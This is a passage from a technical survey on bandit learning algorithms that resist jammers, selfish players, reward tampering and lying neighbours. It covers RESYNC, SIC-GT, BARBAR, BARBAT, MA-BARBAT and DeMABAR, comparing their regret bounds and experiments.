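In RESYNC, a defence that Mahesh and colleagues propose, the honest radios, or defenders, use a collision as the signal to restart. The defence relies on the fact that an attacker can add a collision but cannot remove one, so it can fake the signal but not block it.

The H defenders know their number, their own ranks and the gap Δ between the H-th and (H+1)-th best channels. They divide time into epochs of

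$$8K\left\lceil\frac{\log(2K^2T)}{\Delta^2}\right\rceil+2H^2+H$$

rounds. In an exploring epoch, the defenders test all channels in a staggered order and ignore any observation spoiled by a collision. Each then tells the others whether it needs to restart, because it had a collision or has too few clean observations. If nobody needs to, they all spend the next epoch rotating over the H best channels. In the last H rounds of such an epoch they listen, and a defender that detects a collision in those rounds goes back to exploring.

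A well-timed attack can split the group, so that some defenders explore while others use the best channels. RESYNC repairs the split within one epoch. An exploring defender stays on one of the best channels for H rounds in a row, and a defender rotating over those channels must select the same channel during that time. Both sides notice the collision, whatever the attacker does, and all the defenders explore together in the next epoch.

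Write J for the number of rounds in which an attacker collides with at least one defender. Each attacked epoch can cause at most two bad ones, a split epoch followed by an exploring one. A bad epoch costs at most H times its length, which leads to a regret of order

$$JH^3+\frac{JKH\log(K^2T)}{\Delta^2}.$$

The 2022 preprint gave a bound smaller by a factor of H. Regret is therefore proportional to J, but each collision can add a lot of regret because it can trigger a restart lasting thousands of rounds.

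In the preprint's simulation, five defenders and two attackers shared ten channels for 100,000 rounds. The attackers occupied two channels for the first 3,000 rounds and again for 3,000 rounds starting at round 50,000. Under RESYNC, the defenders stopped losing reward after about 6,000 rounds, restarted when the second attack came, and recovered by round 56,000. SIC-MMAB and an older algorithm had linear regret.

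Most of these attackers' collisions were unnecessary. The simulated epochs lasted about 3,055 rounds, and an attacker that knows the timetable can split the group with one collision at the end of the restart messages. It can then leave the next epoch alone, since everyone will explore afterwards anyway, and collide again after that. About 16 collisions would be enough to keep the defenders from ever settling on the best channels together. Epochs lengthen with $\log T$, so forcing linear regret on RESYNC generally takes on the order of $T/\log T$ collisions, which is sublinear but far more than are needed against SIC-MMAB.

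Defenders can do better if they can tell a hostile collision from a friendly one, for example by using the acknowledgement signals that some radio networks send. Mahesh and colleagues' second algorithm, RESYNC2, uses this information. With it, an attack during exploration spoils only 2K rounds, or 20 with ten channels, and the defenders never return to exploring once they have found the best channels.

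| Algorithm | Bound on team regret | Hostile collisions that can cause linear regret |
|---|---|---|
| SIC-MMAB | no useful bound under attack | order $K^2\log T$ |
| RESYNC | $JH^3+JKH\log(K^2T)/\Delta^2$ | order $T/\log T$ |
| RESYNC2 | $JKH+KH\log(K^2T)/\Delta^2$ | order $T$ |

No algorithm can avoid regret proportional to J. Mahesh and colleagues prove this with an attacker that picks one of the K channels at random and stays on it for J rounds. With probability H/K, that channel is one of the H best, and the defenders must either collide with the attacker or use a worse channel. Either choice loses them at least Δ per round, so the expected regret is at least $JH\Delta/K$.

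The lower bound has the same dependence on J as the upper bounds, up to a logarithmic factor for RESYNC, but the other factors differ greatly. With ten channels, a gap of 0.3 and 100,000 rounds, RESYNC's bound is about 60,000 times larger than the lower bound, ignoring constants.

### Selfish radios

A selfish radio tries to maximise its own reward and harms others only when doing so increases that reward. Boursier and Perchet (2020), in *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits*, point out that defences against jammers can reward selfish behaviour. A group that resists jamming has to leave a channel that someone keeps blocking, so a selfish radio can imitate a jammer on the best channel and soon have it to itself. To discourage this, the others have to return and collide with it, which is the wrong response to a real jammer.

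The SIC-GT algorithm adapts SIC-MMAB to selfish players. The receiver repeats each message back to the sender. Tampering can only turn 0s into 1s, so a message altered on the way out can't return in its original form, and the sender notices. A player might also lie about its own results, so two leaders collect the reports, leave out the highest and lowest for each channel, and check that they agree.

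If anyone detects cheating, all players punish the group for the rest of the game. They choose channels at random, favouring the better ones, so that no channel gives the cheat more than $(1-1/K)^{M-1}$ of the average reward it would have earned by cooperating. With ten channels and five players, the limit is 66%. Choosing uniformly at random might not be enough. If the best channel gives 0.9 and the next four give 0.4, a cooperative player averages 0.5, but a cheat that stayed on the best channel would still get 0.59.

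With this threat in place, a player can gain at most order log T by deviating, and if nobody deviates, the team's regret is also of order log T. The threat depends on players seeing collisions. If they see only their own rewards, they can't tell an occupied channel from one that never gives a reward, and Boursier and Perchet prove that no algorithm can then combine sublinear regret with protection against selfishness. *A survey on multi-player bandits* credits Xu and colleagues (2023) with a method for selfish players when colliding players still receive some reward.

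A hostile radio can use the punishment to harm the group. It behaves normally while the players count each other, collides once, and leaves. The others then punish a player who is no longer there, and their regret grows linearly. In Boursier and Perchet's model, with ten channels and five players, a player who reduces another's reward by 100 units also loses about 17 units, apart from a term of order log T. That loss deters players who want reward, but not a jammer who is indifferent to it.

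## Learners that limit the damage from tampered rewards and lying neighbours

A UCB group averages every reward it has received, so early tampering stays in its estimates. If tampering makes an arm look bad, the group rarely pulls that arm again and collects little evidence to correct the mistake. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) addresses both problems for a single learner. Its algorithm, BARBAR (Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse), works in epochs, estimates rewards from the latest epoch only, and never permanently drops an arm. Most later robust group learners build on it.

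### How BARBAR forgets

At the start of each epoch, BARBAR has an estimate $\hat\Delta_k$ of how far each arm k falls short of the best one. It plans about $\lambda/\hat\Delta_k^2$ pulls of arm k, where λ is a fixed sample size, so an arm that looks half as far behind gets four times as many pulls. In epoch m, the estimate is at least $2^{-(m-1)}$, which caps the pulls of any arm at $4^{m-1}\lambda$. The learner picks arms at random in the planned proportions. When the epoch ends, it estimates the gaps again from that epoch's rewards and discards the old averages.

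Gupta and colleagues give a worst case in which arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 and the other arms always give 0. Suppose there are 20 arms. Without an attack, BARBAR soon spends most of its time on arm 1 and pulls each of the others about λ times per epoch. Epoch 5 lasts about 275λ rounds, so an attacker who reduces arm 1's reward to 0 throughout that epoch uses a corruption budget of 275λ. With the same budget, the attacker could instead swap the rewards of arms 1 and 2. The table shows the regret over the next three epochs for both attacks, in multiples of λ and ignoring chance variation.

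| Epoch | Regret without tampering | Regret if arm 1 paid 0 in epoch 5 | Regret if arms 1 and 2 were swapped in epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.1 | 19,456 | 1,044 |
| 7 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 21.4 |
| 8 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

After the swap, BARBAR treats arm 2 as the best arm for one epoch. It still pulls arm 1 a little over λ times, which is enough to show that arm 1 has a reward of 1. In epoch 7 it pulls the bad arms slightly more than usual, because the margin it subtracts for uncertainty depends on the previous gap estimate. By epoch 8 the attack no longer has any effect.

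An attacker does far more damage by making all the arms look equal than by promoting a wrong one. When the arms look equal, BARBAR gives every arm the maximum number of pulls, which lengthens epoch 6 from about 1,000λ rounds to 20,480λ. The attacker causes about 71 units of regret for each unit of tampering.

In general, the proof shows that the influence of a tampered epoch on the gap estimates falls at least eightfold with each further epoch. The cap on pulls grows only fourfold, so the bound on the extra regret halves each time, and the total stays proportional to the tampering. With high probability, regret is at most of order

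$$KC+\sum_k\frac{\log^2T}{\Delta_k}.$$

The regret bound for an earlier algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues (2018) multiplies C by $K\sum_k 1/\Delta_k$. With 20 arms and gaps of 0.1, that factor is 3,800, compared with 20 for BARBAR. No learner can avoid a term of order C. If two arms give rewards of 0 and 1, an adversary can swap their rewards at random in half of the first 2C rounds, and the learner can't tell from those rounds which arm is better.

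The published constants are far too large for practical use. With 20 arms, a million rounds and a 5% chance of failure, λ is about 11,300, so the first epoch takes 227,000 rounds. In the example above, BARBAR would lose about 707,000 of a possible million even without an attack, while UCB's bound on the loss is about 2,200.

### Fixing the length of an epoch

The factor K in BARBAR's bound arises because the attacker can stretch an epoch. Hu and Chen's version, BARBAT (2025), prevents this by fixing the length of epoch $m$ in advance at about $K4^{m-1}\lambda$ rounds. The learner tests the apparently bad arms as in BARBAR and gives all remaining rounds to the arm that did best in the previous epoch.

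In the 20-arm example, epoch 5 now lasts 5,120λ rounds instead of 275λ. An attacker who sets arm 1's rewards to 0 throughout epoch 5 still causes 19,456λ of regret in epoch 6, but needs nearly 19 times as much tampering. Each unit of tampering now causes 3.8 units of regret instead of 71.

Giving one arm so many rounds is risky if chance has made the wrong arm look best. Hu and Chen therefore require stronger evidence in later epochs, where a mistake would last longer. Their bound for a single learner is of order $C+\sum_k\log^2T/\Delta_k$, plus a term that does not grow with T. They say this answers Gupta and colleagues' open question of whether the factor K multiplying C can be removed. Liu and colleagues had already removed it in 2021, with a bound of order $C+K\log^2T/\Delta$, where Δ is the smallest gap. Hu and Chen improve the second term, which is much smaller in their bound when only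 a few arms are close to the best.

### Three ways to share the work

In Liu and colleagues' algorithm, each agent explores its own share of the arms plus the arm that currently looks best. After each epoch, the group's leader marks arms as active or bad. Each epoch is four times as long as the last, but a bad arm's share of the rounds falls fourfold, so its agent tests it about the same number of times in each epoch. If a bad arm starts to look much better than it did when the leader rejected it, the leader reconsiders it, but reactivates it only if it comes close to the current best arm. An adversary therefore can't revive a bad arm by making it look slightly better.

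In MA-BARBAT, Hu and Chen's multi-agent version, all agents choose arms with the same probabilities rather than dividing the work. Each agent broadcasts its total reward for every arm at the end of the epoch. M agents therefore finish an epoch in 1/M of the time a single learner would need. Ghaffari and colleagues also fix the length of epochs in advance, but their agents can have different arms.

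On the scale of team regret, with the same arms for everyone, the bounds compare as follows.

| Learner | Damage from tampering | Regret from learning |
|---|---|---|
| M agents running BARBAR alone (2019) | $KC$ | $M\sum_k\log^2T/\Delta_k$ |
| Liu and colleagues (2021) | $MC$ | $K\log^2T/\Delta$ |
| Ghaffari and colleagues (2025) | $C$ | $K\log^2T/\Delta$ |
| Hu and Chen (2025) | $C$ | $\sum_k\log^2T/\Delta_k$ |

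Dividing every entry by M gives the average regret per agent. In MA-BARBAT all agents follow the same plan, so this is also each agent's expected regret.

The second row shows that cooperation divides the team's regret from learning by M but multiplies the damage from tampering by M. If the M agents each ran the single-learner version of Liu and colleagues' algorithm and never communicated, tampering would add only C to the team's regret, since C is already the total over all agents. Judging by these bounds, cooperation lowers the team's regret only while C is below about $K\log^2T/\Delta$. With 20 arms, a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, that threshold is about 26,500, ignoring constant factors. Liu and colleagues left open whether the factor M was necessary, and the two later algorithms show that it is not.

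### Arms that few agents have

When agents have different arms, Ghaffari and colleagues' bound on the damage grows by a factor of $M/M_{\min}$, the number of agents divided by the number with the rarest arm. In a shop with 20 servers, the factor is 2 if ten servers have the rarest product and 10 if only two do.

Thin coverage can multiply the damage. Suppose servers 2 to 20 each have their own product that earns 30 cents per visitor, and all of them can fall back on product Z, which earns 25 cents. Server 1 carries Z and all 19 other products, so each of those 19 is on exactly two servers. The attacker subtracts slightly more than 10 cents from every product except Z, on server 1 only. If the group gives both servers' records equal weight, each of the 19 averages drops by more than 5 cents and falls below 25. All 20 servers then switch to Z and lose 5 cents per visitor, or 100 cents per round.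 The corruption budget counts only the largest change at each server in each round, which is about 10 cents in total here. The damage is therefore ten times the corruption, a factor of $M/M_{\min}$.

If each product were on four servers, the attacker would have to subtract 20 cents instead of 10 for the same result, and the factor would be 5. A group can limit the damage by putting its rarest products on more servers. It may also gain by leaving out a rare product, because the bound depends on the least available arm, even a worthless one. A single product on only two of 20 servers raises the guaranteed limit on damage tenfold for the whole group.

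These algorithms all assume that agents report their rewards truthfully. If one member of an MA-BARBAT group lies in every epoch, its false totals enter the common average unchecked. They count as tampering in every round under the bound, so C grows in proportion to T and the guarantee becomes useless.

### Trimming the neighbours' reports

A central server can resist false reports by taking a median. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits*, which Zhu, Koppel and colleagues published in 2023, there is no server, and each agent filters its neighbours' reports itself. In every round, neighbours send it their average reward for each arm and the number of pulls behind that average. The agent knows a limit f on how many of its neighbours are malicious, and for each arm it does the following:

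1. It ignores neighbours that report far fewer pulls of the arm than it has made itself. A parameter κ between 1 and 2 sets how far behind they may be.
2. If more than 2f neighbours remain, it removes the f highest and f lowest averages. Otherwise it uses only its own average.
3. It averages the remaining reports with its own and adds a UCB margin, which is narrower when more reports remain.

Suppose a server's own sale rate for product A is 30%. Five honest neighbours report 27%, 29%, 30%, 31% and 33%, and a malicious one reports 0. With f = 1, the server removes the 0 and the 33%, then averages the remaining reports with its own rate to get 29.4%. A plain average would have given 25.7%. The malicious neighbour could avoid removal by reporting 28%, but that falls between honest reports and does little harm. In general, if at most f reports are false, any false report that survives has an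 honest report at least as high and another at least as low.

The error that gets past the filter shrinks as honest agents gather data, because their averages move closer together. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues recalculate the filtered average from scratch in every round. Many group learners instead mix their neighbours' latest estimates into their own and pass the result on, so small errors that get past the filter would accumulate from round to round.

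Each honest agent's regret stays within the standard bound for UCB alone, whatever its neighbours send. If every agent has at least 3f + 1 neighbours, the team's bound is strictly lower than the sum of the bounds for working alone. The gain is limited, though. With f = 1, κ = 1 and four neighbours who all pass the first check, the leading term falls to 44% of its value for a lone agent. However many neighbours there are, it cannot fall below 25%. The paper's lower bound suggests that an agent could do much better, since it decreases in proportion to the number of neighbours left after subtracting 2f. (As printed, that lower bound contains an extra factor of $\log T$, which would contradict the upper bound.)

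Zhu and colleagues tested the method on four arms that gave a reward 50%, 45%, 40% and 30% of the time. The malicious agent claimed that the second arm was best and copied the pull count of a random honest agent to get past the first check. Over 10,000 rounds, groups of five with one malicious agent had lower regret than agents working alone, even where some agents had fewer than 3f + 1 neighbours. When the links changed from round to round in a group of ten, agents did worse than they would alone in some settings. This does not contradict the theorem in the paper that appears to rule it out, because the theorem compares upper bounds on regret that are too loose at this horizon to predict anything. The bound for a lone agent is about 2,600, while always choosing the worst arm would give a regret of only 2,000.

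### DeMABAR

Hu and colleagues presented DeMABAR at the AAAI conference in 2026. It combines BARBAR's epochs with a trimming filter to handle both tampered rewards and lying neighbours without a server. All agents use the same fixed epoch lengths. Within an epoch, each agent works alone and samples every arm at random, in proportions set by its estimated gaps. At the end, agents exchange their total rewards and planned numbers of pulls. If only rewards can be tampered with, reports can travel over w links, which takes w rounds.

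For each arm, an agent first excludes reports based on too few planned pulls. If this would leave too few reports, it lowers the requirement and includes all the reports again. It then removes equal numbers of the highest and lowest averages and takes the mean of the rest. With ten agents that all receive each other's reports and a tolerated share α of 0.3, it removes three reports from each end and averages the remaining four.

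A DeMABAR agent also applies the filter to its own average and discards it if it is among the extremes, so its neighbours can correct it if an adversary has tampered with its rewards. Zhu and colleagues always include the agent's own average, which protects an honest agent from lying neighbours but not from an adversary who tampers with the agent's own rewards.

Write $v_i$ for the size of the smallest neighbourhood among agent i and the agents it hears from, counting each agent as part of its own neighbourhood, and $v_{\min}$ for the smallest in the whole network. Hu and colleagues bound the regret of each agent by a term of order

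$$\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}\left(\frac{C}{v_{\min}}+\sum_k\frac{\log^2T}{v_i\Delta_k}+\frac{K\log T}{v_{\min}\Delta}\right),$$

apart from factors that depend on the smallest gap. If the adversary tampers with at most a share α of each agent's neighbours, the term with C disappears, however large the budget. If it reaches more than that share, the term returns in full. The filter may now let false averages through, but the agents still test every arm in every epoch, so the damage from each tampered epoch fades as in BARBAR. In the group of ten with α = 0.3, tampering with three agents has no effect on the bound, and tampering with four can add up to order C/4 to each agent's regret.

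The guarantee covers malicious agents that send false messages only if their share is below the tolerated limit, because a liar can freely send false reports in every epoch. Below that limit, the bound has the same form without the C term.

The product $(1-2\alpha)v_i$ is roughly the number of reports an agent can rely on. For the group of ten it is 4. A well-connected agent does not benefit fully from its links if its neighbours have few of their own, because the agents have to plan enough pulls for the neighbour with the fewest sources of data. In a star network with one hub and nine other agents, each outer agent gets data only from the hub and itself, so $v_i$ is 2 for every agent, including the hub.

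### The tests of DeMABAR

Hu and colleagues ran each experiment for 50,000 rounds and averaged the results over 50 trials. They drew each arm's average reward at random between 0.1 and 0.9, with very little noise in the rewards (a standard deviation of 0.01). The adversary tried to steer agents towards arms with average rewards of 0.5 or less.

In the centralised tests, ten agents could all communicate with each other. The budgets were the totals over the whole group.

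| Attacked agents | Budgets with 10 arms | Budgets with 20 arms |
|---|---|---|
| all 10 | 1,500 and 2,000 | 3,000 and 4,000 |
| 3 of 10 | 6,000 and 8,000 | 12,000 and 16,000 |

DeMABAR had the lowest regret throughout, beating the methods of Ghaffari and colleagues and of Hu and Chen, as well as agents that ran robust single-learner algorithms alone. The method of Zhu and colleagues had nearly linear regret, as expected of a UCB learner whose own rewards are under attack. DeMABAR also had the lowest regret in a sparser network where agents exchanged reports only with nearby agents.

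The lead over MA-BARBAT when all ten agents are attacked is surprising, because the two algorithms have essentially the same bound in that case. Two details of the set-up make these results hard to interpret. Under the stated rule, the adversary changes a reward to 0 whenever a good arm returns exactly 1. With average rewards below 0.9 and such low noise, this would almost never happen, so the simulated attack must have followed another rule. The simulation also can't have used the published constants. With ten arms and a tolerated share above 0.3, they would make the first two epochs last more than 88,000 rounds, and DeMABAR would choose arms uniformly at random throughout both.

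A third set of tests had two malicious agents, with at most one next to any honest agent. In one attack, the malicious agents knew the true averages and reported the opposite, such as 0.1 for an arm that averaged 0.9, while exaggerating how much data they had. In the other, they picked a random bias for each arm and added it to their reports, with slightly different noise for each neighbour. DeMABAR again did better than the other group method under both attacks, but IND-FTRL did about as well as DeMABAR. In IND-FTRL, each agent runs a robust algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin (2021) on its own rewards and ignores the other agents.

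Hu and colleagues point out that liars cannot affect an agent that ignores its neighbours, and suggest that the network was too small for cooperation to show its value. The bounds support this explanation. A lone agent running the algorithm of Zimmert and Seldin has regret of order $\log T$, while DeMABAR's bound grows like $\log^2T$ divided by the number of useful reports. Ignoring constants, DeMABAR has the lower bound only with more than $\ln T$ useful reports, or about 11 for 50,000 rounds. With a tolerated share of one third, the neighbourhood must have more than 32 agents. Nobody appears to have tested DeMABAR on a network of that size, so its advantage over ignoring one's neighbours remains a prediction.

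### What the attacker now has to pay

A regret bound also implies the least tampering that could cause linear regret. In MA-BARBAT, tampering adds at most order C/M to each agent's regret, so an attacker needs C of order MT to make every agent lose a fixed amount per round. A budget of that order is also enough, since it can hide a fixed gap between arms from every agent for the whole run. Against CO-UCB, the tampering needed to steer the group was of order $K\log T$. For 20 agents, 20 arms and 100,000 rounds, MT is 2 million and $K\log T$ is about 230, before constants.

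| Learner | Tampering needed before the bound allows linear regret for every agent |
|---|---|
| CO-UCB | $K\log T$ (known attack) |
| Liu and colleagues | $T$ |
| Ghaffari and colleagues | $M_{\min}T$ |
| Hu and Chen | $MT$ |
| DeMABAR, above the tolerated share | $(1-2\alpha)v_{\min}T$ |
| DeMABAR, up to the tolerated share | no amount is enough |

For DeMABAR, the price is of order MT when all agents hear each other, but it can be much lower on a sparse network.

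Except for CO-UCB, these amounts of corruption apply to an attacker that must alter rewards before the agents choose. CO-UCB does not randomise, so an attacker who has seen the group's records can predict its next choice and needs $K\log T$ corruption whether it acts before or after that choice. The epoch-based learners do randomise, and their protection depends on the attacker not knowing which rounds will test which arm.

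An attacker who sees the learner's choice before changing the reward can do the same damage with much less tampering. Suppose a BARBAR learner has one arm that always pays 1 and another that always pays 0.5, and the attacker changes the reward to 0 whenever the learner picks the better arm. The learner soon estimates that the better arm is worse by nearly 0.5. It then picks that arm only about 4λ times per epoch and spends the rest of the epoch on the worse arm, even as the epochs get longer. Over ten epochs, the attacker alters rewards by about 38λ in total and causes about 175,000λ of regret. An attacker who had to act before seeing the choice would need to lower the better arm's reward in all 350,000λ rounds to have the same effect.

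Against this stronger attacker, fixed epochs and repeated testing raise the total tampering needed to suppress each arm only from about $\log T$ to $\log^2 T$. DeMABAR's filter does not have this weakness, because its guarantee allows malicious agents to report anything, and to a neighbour, an agent with tampered rewards is no different from a malicious one. As long as the attacker reaches no more than the tolerated share of any neighbourhood, seeing the choices first does not help it against agents whose rewards it leaves alone. To harm those agents, it has to reach more agents, and it will target small neighbourhoods.

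### What the protection costs

The most visible drawback is the extra factor of $\log T$, which applies even when nobody attacks the agents. It is about 12 for 100,000 rounds. Some single-learner methods, including Zimmert and Seldin's, avoid it, but Hu and Chen note that such methods are hard to adapt to groups that communicate rarely. The epoch-based methods send few messages. DeMABAR needs on the order of $M\log T$ broadcasts, while Zhu and colleagues' agents broadcast in every round, for $MT$ broadcasts in all.

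The filters also require a limit on the number of liars. The guarantee fails if the limit is too low, and the agents throw away honest data if it is too high. In a fully connected group of 20, a tolerated share of 0.1 leaves 16 useful reports and a share of 0.4 leaves four. At 0.475 only one is left, and the bound is no better than for a lone agent running the same kind of algorithm. Agents that test arm recommendations and block bad advisers need neither this limit nor an honest majority. DeMABAR's epoch length also depends on the size of the smallest neighbourhood in the network, so every agent needs to know this size even though it can't observe distant parts of the network.

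When some agents may be malicious, DeMABAR uses reports only from direct neighbours, because a malicious agent could alter anything it passes on. This removes much of the benefit of cooperating on sparse networks. On a ring of 20 honest agents whose rewards may be tampered with, reports can travel over three links, so each agent can use seven reports, including its own. If neighbours may lie, each agent can use only its own report and one from each of its two neighbours. To tolerate one liar among these three, it has to remove the highest and lowest reports, which leaves one report and, according to the bound, no gain from cooperating.
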